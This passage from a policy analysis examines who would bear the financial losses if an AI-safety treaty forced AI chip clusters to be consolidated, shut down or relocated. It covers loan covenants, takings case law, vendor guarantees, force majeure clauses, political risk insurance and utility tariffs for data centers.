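Where chips stay in place, lenders could still repossess them by taking over the borrower's shares, without moving the hardware. But the MIRI draft requires the inspectorate to approve any transfer of chips, and governments would have to decide whether a change in the company's ownership counts as one. Lenders already face similar legal complications. 9fin, a debt-market news service, reports that bankers struggled to structure an Indonesian chip loan of $3 billion to $4 billion because some of the data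 center's users were Chinese companies, which face legal limits on buying certain chips.

Resale gives lenders weak protection even without new rules. Data Gravity cites a three-year record of used data-center GPU sales that covers only 10,911 units, sold for $26.3 million in total, while the model campus has 100,000 chips. According to the essay, a cluster that is two to three years old might fetch 50 to 70 percent of its original price if the buyer takes it over while it is running, but only 30 to 50 percent if a distressed owner has to dismantle it. For the model campus, that means $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion for a running cluster and $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion for a dismantled one. With $1.8 billion outstanding, the lender would recover the full loan if the cluster were sold running but could lose up to $0.6 billion if it were dismantled.

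Some lenders also depend on the borrower renting the chips out again. In August CoreWeave (2026) said the new loan would last about five years, while the customer contracts behind it averaged about three. CoreWeave will therefore have to renew those contracts or find other customers before it has repaid the debt. If a training ban has pushed other chip owners into the inference market by then, rents could be a fifth to a third lower, on the estimates given earlier.

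Lenders may also stop lending partway through a project. The March loan lets the borrower draw money until June 2027. If its funding conditions resemble those of the May loan, a mandate sending the servers to a distant site could leave the borrower with no loan to pay for hardware it has already ordered. A scheme that paid only for delivered chips would not cover that hardware.

### Default without a missed payment

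Chip loans also require the borrower's income to exceed its debt payments by a set margin. The May loan requires income of at least 1.35 times the payments, and the March loan 1.15 times. If the borrower's income falls below the minimum, it can be in default even if it has made every payment on time.

Suppose the model campus pays 10 percent interest. Over the next year it owes $0.6 billion of principal and $0.18 billion of interest, or $0.78 billion in total. Its customer contract yields $1.2 billion, 1.54 times that amount. Under the middle assumptions, limits on use cut that income by 20 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.23. The campus could still make every payment, but it would breach the May loan's limit.

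A brief stoppage could do more harm than a lasting cut in income, because the ratio in the May agreement covers only the most recent three months. If the campus earned nothing for one of those months, its ratio would be about 1.03, below both limits.

An owner can sometimes fix a breach of a loan's terms by putting in more money. From late October 2026, CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which covers an earlier loan for chips that serve OpenAI, allows this for no more than three consecutive months in any four. If relocating the chips took the MIRI draft's full 120 days, the owner could use up that allowance before they were running again.

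Debt payments would also exhaust the cash reserve in less than two months. CoreWeave (2025) borrowed up to $2.6 billion under that loan, and the amendment requires a $100 million reserve until August 2027. A reserve in the same proportion to the model campus's original loan would be about $115 million.

The March and May loans also contain cross-default terms, under which a default on certain other debts puts these loans in default too. This is one way payment problems could spread between firms, as in Van Nieuwerburgh and Su's stress test. If many lenders then sold chips at once, prices could fall further.

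### Dividing the payment for the model campus

If the government takes the chips at the model campus and the lender has no claim on anything else, the lender collects up to $1.8 billion and the owner gets what remains.

| Basis of the payment | Government pays | Lender receives | Owner receives | Lender's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale price | $1.40bn | $1.40bn | Nothing | $0.40bn |
| Replacement cost less depreciation | $2.00bn | $1.80bn | $0.20bn | None |
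| Book value with a six-year life | $2.67bn | $1.80bn | $0.87bn | None |
| Contracted income | $2.98bn | $1.80bn | $1.18bn | None |

The last row is favorable to the owner because it includes about $0.7 billion of the contract's value that pays for the building. Without that amount, the owner would keep about $0.5 billion.

The order of claims also affects who has a reason to appeal. If the government offers $1.4 billion, the first $0.4 billion of any increase goes to the lender. An owner with no other liability for the loan would gain nothing from a modest increase and might not ask for one, so the lender needs its own right to appeal. An owner that had guaranteed the loan, as CoreWeave did in May, would have a reason to appeal because it would owe the $0.4 billion shortfall.

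Charges for early repayment can add to the debt. If the May lenders demand full repayment after a default, the borrower owes an extra 2 percent of the principal if the default occurs in the loan's second year, or 1 percent if it occurs in the third. At 1 percent, the model campus would owe another $18 million. A scheme could cancel these charges where the government's order caused the default, or include them in the owner's claim.

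Existing loan terms may cover a forced shutdown. The May agreement defines a "Casualty Event" to include equipment "rendered unfit for its intended use for any reason whatsoever". A lender could argue that this includes chips that inspectors have switched off. Loan agreements commonly use such definitions to set when money received for lost equipment must go toward the debt.

### The lender's own right to compensation

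US law protects some lenders directly. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a shipbuilder making boats for the Navy had not paid its materials suppliers. Maine law gave the suppliers liens, which are claims on property that secure a debt. When the shipbuilder defaulted, the government took title to the unfinished hulls and the materials, and the suppliers could not enforce their liens against it. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the value of the liens and owed the suppliers compensation.

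A chip lender with a valid lien could make the same claim if the government took the chips. The government would not have to pay twice, because a lien is worth no more than the property securing it. If the model campus's chips were worth $1.4 billion, the lender's lien would be worth that much, and the other $0.4 billion of the loan would be an ordinary debt.

The customer contract is the security that lenders value most, but it may have much less legal protection than the chips. Omnia lost its steel case because it had only a contract and no claim on the steel itself. A chip lender has security in both the chips and the contract, so it could cite *Armstrong* for the chips, but the government would cite *Omnia* against a claim for lost customer payments.

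*Armstrong* would also be less useful to lenders if the government only ordered the chips switched off. In *Armstrong*, the government acquired the boats for its own use and left the liens worthless. Under a shutdown order, the liens would remain in force, but on hardware that earned nothing. Lenders would probably face the same difficulties as the owner in showing that a taking had occurred.

### Guarantees and backstops

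Some lenders and landlords can turn to a guarantor, but only if the event specified in the guarantee has happened. The largest such guarantee, from Nvidia, supports a planned OpenAI data center in Ohio, which the SoftBank company SB Energy will build and own. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion. The one it signed in August is capped at $105 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*.

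Nvidia owes money under this guarantee only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall. Nvidia can also postpone a decision for up to a year while paying the project's costs, and that delay might be long enough to outlast a six-month ban.

A government order would not by itself trigger the guarantee. If OpenAI kept paying rent for a site it could not use, Nvidia would owe nothing, however far the site's value had fallen. If the order made OpenAI insolvent, Nvidia could face a very large claim, because few other tenants would pay the same rent under the same restrictions. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would then be worth little. The guarantee expires if OpenAI ends a lease in a way the lease allows, so if a lease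 let OpenAI leave after a change in the law, Nvidia could be released and SB Energy and its lenders left with the loss.

The guarantee does not cover the chips. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* lists data-center, power and transmission costs as the guaranteed value, and Data Gravity notes that the contract treats Nvidia's own equipment separately. According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the guarantee takes effect in phases as the buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030. If a consolidation order came in 2027, SB Energy would not yet have a guarantee.

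Meta's guarantee for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a different trigger. Meta said when it announced the financing in October 2025 that its leases would run for four years at first, with options to extend. It may owe a capped payment if it gives up a lease during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth too little. An order that led Meta to leave could therefore trigger a payment without a default. Investors have relied heavily on Meta's promises, and the investment firm Pimco holds about $18 billion of the project's A+ rated debt, according to Data Gravity.

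Nvidia has also agreed to buy computing capacity that some borrowers cannot sell. Its promise to CoreWeave covers $6.3 billion of capacity through 2032, according to Data Gravity, and Chuang and Liu report similar promises to two Asian borrowers, Zankore and GMI Cloud. These companies could ask Nvidia to buy their unsold capacity if a training ban drove customers away. But if inspectors switched the chips off, there would be no capacity to sell, and Nvidia might owe nothing.

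These promises are less reliable in a consolidation than in an ordinary bankruptcy, because Nvidia would face claims from several borrowers just as its sales of new chips fell. Data Gravity calls this kind of vendor support "brilliant right up until it is correlated". If a guarantor had already paid a lender, a scheme would also need to let the guarantor take over the lender's claim, so that the government did not compensate both.

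### Preventing defaults

The government could pay compensation into the account the lenders already control, and the loan agreement would determine how to divide it. Lenders would then have less reason to seize and sell the chips while the owner disputed the price. As in *Miller*, the government could pay its own estimate first and settle the difference later.

The government would still have to decide whether to cover a lender's shortfall. Paying the full $1.8 billion owed on chips worth $1.4 billion would keep the loss from spreading to the lender's own creditors. But the extra $0.4 billion would protect a lender that had charged interest for taking risk. A government worried about contagion could lend the lender the $0.4 billion instead of giving it away.

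For a temporary shutdown, the government could order a standstill, which suspends loan payments and coverage tests. Over six months, the model campus would postpone about $0.39 billion of payments and accrue about $0.09 billion of unpaid interest. After a two-year standstill, however, the debt would have grown to about $2.2 billion, while the chips, then four years old, would have a book value of $0.8 billion on a five-year schedule. The owner would avoid default during the shutdown but would probably default soon afterward.

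For the model campus, the government could keep the debt at $1.8 billion by advancing the interest, about $15 million a month, and deducting it from later compensation. The chips securing the loan would still lose value as they aged, so this too works best for a short interruption.

Lenders might agree to a standstill voluntarily. Every lender on the loan for OpenAI's chips accepted the December 2025 changes to it. Investors can trade the May 2026 loan (CoreWeave, 2026), so its lenders may be numerous and keep changing, which could make agreement harder to reach. A law could bind every lender at once, but some might sue, arguing that the delay had taken the value of their liens. The government could defend a six-month delay more easily than one that outlasted the chips.

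## Reading contracts and insurance policies for who carries the risk

Private contracts divide much of the loss before any government pays compensation. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Such a contract protects the provider if a customer no longer needs the chips, but it may not help if a government order stops the provider from supplying them.

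### Force majeure

A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event beyond its control, such as a flood or a war. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, lists "government actions or restrictions" among these events.

If a government ordered the chips switched off, the clause would probably excuse CoreWeave from supplying them, and OpenAI would not have to pay for the missing service. After 30 consecutive days, OpenAI could cancel the affected order and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave had not yet earned. But the clause does not excuse payment for services CoreWeave does supply, so OpenAI would still owe the full fee for working chips even if it could lawfully do very little with them.

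| Government order | CoreWeave's duty to supply | OpenAI's fees | OpenAI's prepaid fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in place and limit training | Continues | Due in full | CoreWeave keeps them |
| Relocate within 120 days | Excused while the chips are offline | Stop while the chips are offline | Unused part returns if OpenAI cancels after 30 days offline |
| Switch off for six months | Excused | Stop | Unused part returns if OpenAI cancels after 30 days |
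| Surrender or destroy | Excused, unless CoreWeave can reasonably use other chips | Stop | Unused part returns if OpenAI cancels after 30 days |

These are likely readings, but the order forms for specific purchases prevail over the master agreement and could set different terms. Lawyers could also dispute the clause itself. It covers only events that CoreWeave cannot reasonably get around, so OpenAI could demand service from a declared facility if CoreWeave had spare capacity there. The list of events ends with "any other similar unforeseeable event", which suggests that the government action must be unforeseeable too. CoreWeave would find that harder to show for a contract signed after treaty talks had begun.

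A separate clause cancels fees when CoreWeave suspends service to obey a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. An order from an international inspectorate might not qualify until a national agency adopted it. Because the clause has an exception for customers at fault, OpenAI could still owe the fees if inspectors shut down a cluster solely because OpenAI had breached the contract, for instance by running an illegal training job.

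CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, initially protects the customer less. Its force majeure clause excuses only CoreWeave, and Meta's fees stop only after an interruption has lasted for a period that the companies keep confidential. Meta can leave without cost and recover its prepaid fees if the interruption lasts long enough. If the Meta contracts behind CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan follow these terms, a long shutdown could leave the lenders with idle chips and no paying customer.

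### Illegality and frustration

When a contract does not settle who carries the risk, courts can apply two general rules. One is illegality, under which a party does not have to do something that a new law forbids. For example, CoreWeave could refuse to run a banned training job. The rule seldom helps a customer that owes money, because paying remains legal.

Frustration applies when an event destroys the purpose both parties had in making the contract, even though they could still perform the contract. Courts require the loss of purpose to be almost total, and a bad bargain is not enough. A customer that proved frustration might also recover money it had paid for services not yet supplied.

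An AI developer after a training ban would be in a similar position to the tenant in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a wartime California case. The tenant had taken a five-year lease on a site to sell new cars, and a few months later the federal government restricted new-car sales. The landlords waived the lease's limits on his use of the site and offered to reduce the rent, but he left anyway. The California Supreme Court held that he still owed rent, partly because the site remained valuable for other businesses and partly because wartime restrictions had been foreseeable. The decision would not bind a court hearing a dispute over the CoreWeave contracts, because New York law governs both, but New York courts also apply the frustration rule narrowly.

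### Changes in the law, termination and rent

A change-in-law clause settles in advance who pays when a new law makes a contract more expensive or impossible to perform. The published text of the OpenAI agreement has no separate clause of this kind. Under the lease filed with Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), CoreWeave rents a 150-megawatt data center and must pay to keep its use of the space legal, including under laws passed after it signed. CoreWeave would therefore probably pay for any monitoring or security that a treaty required of its own operations. Without CoreWeave's consent, the landlord may not take steps that lead to a law limiting the building's use as a data center, but this does not protect CoreWeave from a law the landlord did nothing to bring about.

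Termination payments depend on why a contract ends. If Meta stopped paying and CoreWeave ended the contract, Meta would owe all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earned from selling the servers or renting them to someone else. A customer that walked away after a training ban could therefore owe billions. If the government forced CoreWeave to switch off for long enough to end the same contract, Meta would owe nothing for the remaining years.

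The lease gives the tenant, CoreWeave, fewer ways out. CoreWeave owes rent "without any abatement, offset or deduction whatsoever", except where the lease specifically provides otherwise. If it chooses to leave early, it must pay all the remaining base rent. The lease defines a "Taking" as a government taking of the land, the building or the landlord's own equipment there, so an order to surrender CoreWeave's chips would not count as one. CoreWeave would have little prepaid rent at stake, because it generally pays no more than a month in advance.

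A neocloud can therefore lose its income while still owing rent. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* reports that two earlier leases should bring Applied Digital about $7 billion over 15 years. At the same rate per megawatt, a 150-megawatt building would rent for about $280 million a year. During a two-year shutdown, CoreWeave could owe about $560 million in rent, plus loan payments and any take-or-pay electricity charges.

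A lease protects the landlord only while the tenant can pay. According to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), the company made agreements in March 2026 to strengthen the credit of the tenants under two of its CoreWeave leases.

### A dispute over five years of rent

Suppose an AI developer has agreed to pay $1 billion a year for five years of computing capacity, on the same terms as OpenAI's contract. A treaty then bans large training runs but lets the developer keep running existing models. If market rents fall by 19 to 34 percent, as estimated earlier, the developer pays $190 million to $340 million a year above the market rate, or $0.95 billion to $1.7 billion over five years.

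The developer first claims force majeure. The provider answers that it is still supplying working chips and that the clause does not excuse payment for them. The provider should win on this point.

The developer then argues that the contract is frustrated because it rented the cluster to train models. But companies often rent capacity for more than one purpose. When CoreWeave (2025) announced an earlier contract with OpenAI, it said the capacity was for "model training and services", and a developer with a similar deal could still use the chips to serve customers. The argument would be stronger if the contract specified that the cluster was solely for training.

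Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could slow the connections between chips. If the order form promised a certain network speed, the developer's best argument may be that the provider is no longer supplying what it sold. The developer could refuse to pay for the missing performance and, after 30 days, try to cancel the order. The provider would reply that the developer must pay for services performed "in whole or in part". The contract does not make clear whether the developer owes the full fee for a slower service or only a share of it.

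If the treaty bans training but doesn't change the hardware, the developer bears the fall in rents. If slower connections allow the developer to cancel its contract, it can recover its unused prepayments and rent similar capacity at the new price, which leaves the provider with the loss. A government's choice of enforcement method could therefore shift more than $1 billion from one company to another, even if the chips did the same work under both methods.

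The developer might also stop paying. Under the Meta contract's termination terms, it would then owe the same $0.95 billion to $1.7 billion, which is $5 billion minus the $3.3 billion to $4.05 billion the provider could earn from new customers. The provider might accept less to avoid a long search for customers, or because it feared the developer would go bankrupt.

A compensation scheme would need to account for such contracts. In the earlier estimate, monitoring in place cost the owner of the model campus $0.8 billion, but only if its customer could pay less. If the customer had to keep paying in full, about $0.6 billion of that loss would fall on the customer over the three years left on the contract. A scheme that still paid the owner the full $0.8 billion would be compensating it mostly for the customer's loss.

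### Political risk insurance

Standard property insurance often excludes government seizure, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies can buy separate political risk insurance, which Clifford Chance's *A Guide to Political Risk Insurance* (2024) describes as protection against losses from certain political acts or political violence. Buyers often use it for foreign investments.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, is a large public insurer. Its standard *Contract of Guarantee for Equity Investments* (2016) covers expropriation, which includes government action that deprives an investor of ownership or control. Expropriation also includes the loss of a right essential to the investment's financial viability, but MIGA (2017) explains that a loss this serious normally means the business is insolvent or close to it. A 20 percent cut in income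 would not bring the model campus to that point.

The form's suggested cover is 90 percent of the investor's share of net book value, which is the book value of tangible assets minus debts. The model campus has $4.2 billion of assets and a $1.8 billion loan, so its net book value is $2.4 billion. If the campus were abroad and the host government seized it, the owner could claim $2.16 billion, provided the policy limit were high enough. The owner would receive nothing extra for a profitable customer contract.

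The loss must usually last 180 days in a row before MIGA pays. The waiting period used to be twice as long, and a risky project may still face a longer one. A 120-day relocation would be too short to qualify, and a six-month ban would barely be long enough. MIGA then has up to 30 days to decide on a complete claim and another 30 to pay. A neocloud could run out of cash long before the money arrived.

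The main obstacle to an investor's claim is an exclusion for good-faith, non-discriminatory rules of general application, including public safety rules, unless the government designed them to confiscate property. A duty to consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would fit this description closely. The investor would have a better claim if the host government enforced the duty only against foreign owners, or used it as a pretext to take chips for its own projects.

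Slides from the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC, 2024), a government agency, describe its cover more broadly, including "regulatory overreach" that deprives an investor of its fundamental rights. Whether a safety treaty counted as overreach would depend on the policy's wording.

MIGA also does not cover losses from genuine court decisions or a legislature's failure to act. Shihata explains that MIGA could hardly pay claims based on what local law should have provided and then seek the money from the host government. If a parliament failed to fund compensation, or a court refused to award it, the owner could not claim on that ground alone. MIGA excludes losses from laws already in force when the policy begins, so an owner would have to buy cover before the host country adopted a consolidation law.

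### Why owners cannot insure against their own government

Expropriation cover usually applies only to acts of the host government, meaning the government of the foreign country where the investment is. An American company with a data center in Texas has no host government in this sense, so the policy would not cover its loss there. It also would not cover the loss if the United States ordered the company to switch off chips at a site it owned in Indonesia.

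MIGA and the DFC do not insure investors against acts of their own governments, partly because both exist to support investment abroad. An investor may also have influence over its own government and could help bring about the loss it had insured. MIGA's contract form addresses a similar problem with host governments by excluding any act that the investor agreed to. An AI company that had negotiated its own consolidation terms with a host government might therefore lose its cover.

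After paying a claim, MIGA takes over the investor's rights against the host government, and the investor must not weaken them. Owners could therefore lose their insurance if a public scheme made them give up all further claims. Clifford Chance's *Claiming under Political Risk Insurance* (2025) advises policyholders to check these rights, any waiting period and the rules on notifying insurers. MIGA would also reduce its payout by any amount a public scheme paid, which limits double compensation. A foreign owner might have a further claim under an investment treaty.

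### Insurers' capacity

Even a valid claim could exceed what insurers will cover. MIGA insures up to $250 million per project on its own account, about 12 percent of the model campus's $2.16 billion claim, and can arrange more through other insurers. Prosper Africa, a US government initiative, gives the DFC's limit as $1 billion, less than half the claim. CoreWeave valued its earlier OpenAI contract at up to $11.9 billion, almost 12 times the DFC limit.

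The middle estimate of the worldwide loss, $280 billion, is 280 times the DFC's limit for a single policy. Private insurers could add capacity, but a treaty would be an unusually bad risk for them because it could produce claims in many countries at once. Insurers can normally expect few governments to seize property in the same year. Governments own MIGA and the DFC, so taxpayers in the countries that had adopted the treaty could end up paying for very large payouts.

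### Terms that companies could add now

A customer could ask for the right to end the contract, or to pay less, if a new law banned training. The provider would probably charge more, because lenders value a contract less when the customer can end it. The interest rates on CoreWeave's March and August 2026 loans differed by 3.25 percentage points. If the right to end the contract raised the rate on a new $3.0 billion loan by the same amount, first-year interest would rise by about $98 million.

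A provider could instead require customers to keep paying in full during a government-ordered shutdown. Meta's contract has a mild version of this term, under which its fees continue for an initial period. Customers would want a lower price for accepting a longer period, and their promise to pay would be worth little if the shutdown bankrupted them.

The two sides could also agree to share any fall in market rents equally. In the five-year dispute, each would bear $95 million to $170 million a year. The provider would give up its claim to the full fee, and the developer would give up the chance to cancel and pay only the market price. They would need to choose a rental index in advance, and the index might not match the chips in the contract.

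Customers who prepay need separate protection, because a bankrupt provider may never refund them. A customer could insist that an independent bank hold its prepayments until the provider had earned them, but the provider could not then use the money to buy chips. If the provider had to borrow $500 million at 10 percent instead, the term would cost it $50 million a year in interest.

Tenants could ask to suspend rent whenever the law prevented them from running their chips. For a 150-megawatt building, each year of suspension would shift about $280 million in costs to the landlord. The landlord would want a higher rent or a limit on the length of the suspension, and its lender might refuse to finance the building without that limit.

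The cheapest step may be for the owner and customer to agree in advance how to divide any government compensation. Under *Omnia*, a customer that had to pay for chips it could not fully use would probably have no claim of its own against the government, so the owner could promise it a share of any payment for the same period. This would cost the owner nothing unless the government paid, but the lenders would have to agree because they normally have the first claim on the money.

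## Dealing with emptied buildings, power contracts and grid upgrades

An owner whose chips are removed still has a building made for them, a grid connection and an obligation to pay for electricity. At the model campus, the building and grid upgrades cost $2.0 billion and have a book value of $1.8 billion. The middle estimate assumed that an emptied site keeps half its value, but some parts would sell much better than others.

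| Part of the site | Possible new use | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Housing, warehouses or industry | Remote land is cheap |
| Building shell | Ordinary data center, warehouse or factory | Cost of conversion |
| High-density cooling | Other AI chips | Few other users need so much |
| Substation | Any large electricity user nearby | The utility may own it |
| On-site generators | Selling power, or resale to another site | Permits, age and moving costs |
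| Grid connection | Another data center or a factory | The utility may have to approve a transfer |

### Why an AI hall suits ordinary servers poorly

Until a few years ago, a rack of servers typically drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, according to Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025). Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI data center near Atlanta that supplies about 140 kilowatts to each rack. If a new tenant replaced those racks with the same number of ordinary 10-kilowatt racks, the tenant would use only about 7 percent of the available power. A 150-megawatt hall filled the same way would draw about 11 megawatts.

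The cooling would be just as oversized. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 35 kilowatts per rack, so AI halls pipe liquid to the chips, while most ordinary servers rely on air. Many AI halls also have some air cooling. An executive quoted in Data Center Frontier's *DCF Trends Summit 2025* said the liquid may remove only 60 to 70 percent of the heat. In a 140-kilowatt rack, that leaves at least 42 kilowatts for the air system, more than an ordinary rack produces. The air system would therefore keep ordinary servers cool, but the expensive liquid system would go unused.

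The power supply may not suit ordinary servers either. AI halls are moving to higher direct-current voltages inside the rack, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026), so ordinary servers could need different equipment. Microsoft left out on-site generators, backup batteries and duplicate power feeds for its Atlanta GPUs because the local grid is reliable. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, but a hospital or bank using the building would expect the new owner to add backup power.

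### What the grid connection is worth

The connection may keep its value because large supplies of power are scarce. Morgan Lewis' *Adaptive Reuse of Vacant Real Estate for Data Centers* (2025) describes a former office building in Chicago that sold for $12 million in July 2024 and later for $40 million, after its owners secured more power and began preparing it for conversion. The buyer plans a 33-megawatt data center. The $28 million increase is about $0.85 million per megawatt, which would be $127 million for a site the size of the model campus.

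That is only one sale, made during a power shortage, and part of the price increase paid for the preparatory work. A treaty that stopped AI data center construction would remove many of the likely bidders, so the price would depend on how much factories and ordinary data centers needed the power.

The owner must also be able to transfer the grid connection. Utilities usually own the lines and substations that customers have paid for, so the owner mainly has a contractual right to draw power. Colorado's regulator has adopted principles that bar a large customer from transferring its contract without the utility's approval and require the new customer to meet credit standards.

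Under the cost split used earlier, the model campus's book value is about $0.76 billion of power equipment, $0.86 billion of land, shell and cooling, and $0.18 billion of grid upgrades. If the power equipment keeps 60 percent of its value, the land, shell and cooling keep 25 percent, and the grid upgrades keep all of theirs, the site is worth about $0.85 billion, close to the middle estimate. If the connection cannot be transferred, making the grid upgrades worthless, and the power equipment keeps only 30 percent, the site is worth about $0.44 billion. These percentages are judgments, but they show how much the site's value depends on its power equipment and grid connection.

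### Sites that gain tenants

Consolidation would also make some buildings more valuable. The relocated chips would need halls with high power density, which are hard to build in older data centers. Bisnow quotes an executive at the computer maker HPE who ruled out retrofitting an air-cooled hall while customers were using it. Owners of existing AI halls could therefore charge high hosting fees if a government approved their halls as monitored facilities.

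At the rent implied by CoreWeave's North Dakota leases, a monitored facility that took in 20 megawatts of other owners' chips would earn about $37 million a year. Governments could auction the right to receive relocated chips and use the proceeds to compensate owners of emptied sites. They would probably also need to cap hosting fees, or the winning bidders could recover the auction price from owners forced to move.

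An emptied AI hall is also a security risk, because a government or company that broke the agreement could fill it with hidden chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a concern that leaving chips intact gives little time to stop a country that defies the agreement. Inspectors might want to keep visiting empty halls or have the liquid cooling removed, and either would put off some buyers.

### Power contracts that outlast the chips

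Many data-center companies sign power purchase agreements to buy electricity from a particular plant at an agreed price, often for ten years or more. Sometimes the utility buys the power and recovers the cost from the data-center company. In 2016 New Mexico's regulator approved a special contract between a utility and Facebook, along with agreements to buy power from solar plants.

A company that no longer needs the power may be able to resell it, so its loss is the difference between the contract price and the market price. Suppose the model campus has agreed to pay $60 per megawatt-hour for enough power to run at 90 percent of capacity, and the market price is $45. The owner would resell the power at a loss of about $18 million a year. If the market price rose above $60, the owner would make a profit.

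Utilities also charge large customers for the capacity they reserve, measured in kilowatts, whether or not they use it. These minimum charges work like the take-or-pay contracts for computing capacity. At an assumed $10 per kilowatt a month, a minimum of 85 percent would cost the model campus:

**150,000 kW × 85% × $10 × 12 months = $15.3 million a year**

The owner would owe this amount even with no chips running, but it is less than 1 percent of the cost of the building and grid upgrades. Ten years of payments are worth about $94 million today at a 10 percent discount rate, roughly a tenth of the expected fall in the site's value. The earlier estimate of $2.5 billion for a two-year shutdown assumed that running costs would stop along with income, so these charges would add about $31 million to it.

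### Tariffs that make data centers pay for leaving

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered the utility AEP Ohio to file a special tariff (a set of prices and terms) for data centers, to protect other customers from paying for transmission lines that data centers might not fully use. For up to 12 years, large new data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve. The minimum starts lower during a ramp-up of up to four years, which counts toward the 12.

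Ending the power contract early saves little. According to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*, a customer may end the contract after eight years by giving three years' notice or paying an exit fee equal to three years of charges. If the model campus closed two years into a 12-year contract, it would pay $91.8 million for the next six years plus a $45.9 million exit fee. That totals $137.7 million, compared with $153 million for staying to the end.

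The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) examines how other states handle the same risk. Minnesota and North Carolina approved similar rules in 2026, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission and WHQR's *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (2026). North Carolina's rules include a 75 percent minimum, according to Storme Smith's *N.C. commission approves Duke Energy rate increase* (2026).

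| State and utility | Minimum charge, as a share of reserved power | Contract length | Cost of leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power), February 2025 | 90% | At least 12 years, after a ramp-up of up to 5 | Three years of minimum charges |
| Ohio (AEP Ohio), July 2025 | 85% | Up to 12 years | Three years of minimum charges, after year eight |
| Virginia (Dominion), November 2025 | 85% for power lines, 60% for generation | 14 years | All remaining minimum charges, less any capacity another customer takes over |
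| Minnesota (Xcel), May 2026 | 80% | 15 years | Fee tied to 80% of reserved capacity, with 24 months' notice |
| North Carolina (Duke), November 2026 | 75% | At least 10 to 15 years | Termination fee, plus a charge for new power plants |

Oregon is stricter about who pays for local lines. Its Public Utility Commission requires large data centers to pay the full cost of expanding the distribution system for them, and sets a 90 percent minimum for transmission and generation. Texas has eased its requirements. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended deadlines.

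Utilities also want collateral in case a customer cannot pay. AEP Ohio asks for half of the minimum charges over the whole contract, or about $92 million for the model campus, ignoring the lower early charges. Customers with strong credit ratings and ample cash can post less, so the requirement falls mainly on financially weaker companies such as neoclouds. Dominion asks for $1.5 million per megawatt, or $225 million for a site of this size, but can reduce that by up to 70 percent for a customer with good credit.

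These demands discourage speculative projects. AEP Ohio told its regulator in February 2026 that requests totaling 30,000 megawatts had shrunk to 5,642 megawatts of signed contracts once customers had to commit money. But this is the utility's own account and concerns projects that were never built, so it does not show that collateral would cover the bill if many working data centers closed at once. Much of the collateral consists of letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay if the customer does not. After a treaty, the same banks could face demands from several utilities and then have to recover the money from struggling customers.

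Opponents also doubt that minimum charges protect anyone. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that PUCO offered no analysis showing that the minimums would prevent cost shifts. The association's expert witness had testified that the tariff could instead add several billion dollars to customers' costs.

Two gaps in these rules matter particularly for consolidation. The first is that many of them apply only to new contracts. AEP Ohio exempts data centers that had already signed, unless they expand substantially, though North Carolina's rates also cover existing sites. The second is that it may be unclear whether a customer owes the minimum when the government has forbidden it to operate. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers*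 (2026) describes the state's model tariff as requiring a customer to pay even if it "chooses to curtail, reduce, suspend, or terminate service". An owner under a shutdown order could argue that it did not choose to stop.

The options for reducing reserved capacity are also too slow for a sudden order. Dominion lets a customer give up 20 percent of its reserved capacity without charge and another 30 percent if someone else takes it over, but each reduction needs 36 months' notice, while the MIRI draft allows 120 days for consolidation.

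### How unpaid costs reach other customers

A utility builds a line or plant first and recovers the cost through electricity bills over several decades. If a large customer leaves, the utility still has to pay for most of what it built. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission explains that regulators typically let the utility record the unrecovered amount and collect it through future rates, sometimes after checking that the original investment was prudent. Some states let utilities issue bonds that customers repay through their bills.

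When customers leave, the amount that the remaining customers must pay depends on the share of fixed costs the departing customers were covering. If that share is *s* and they stop paying entirely, everyone else's payments toward fixed costs rise by a fraction *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). Duke expects large data centers to make up 9.2 percent of peak demand at Duke Energy Carolinas by 2035, according to WFAE's *Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (2026). If Duke divided fixed costs in proportion to peak demand and all these data centers left, other customers would pay about 10 percent more toward fixed costs. If the data centers kept paying 75 percent of their share, the increase would be about 2.5 percent. Total bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also include fuel.

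Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that rates should fall when a large customer arrives if sales grow faster than costs. When a campus closes, nearby households might therefore lose those lower rates and also have to pay the remaining cost of its grid upgrades.

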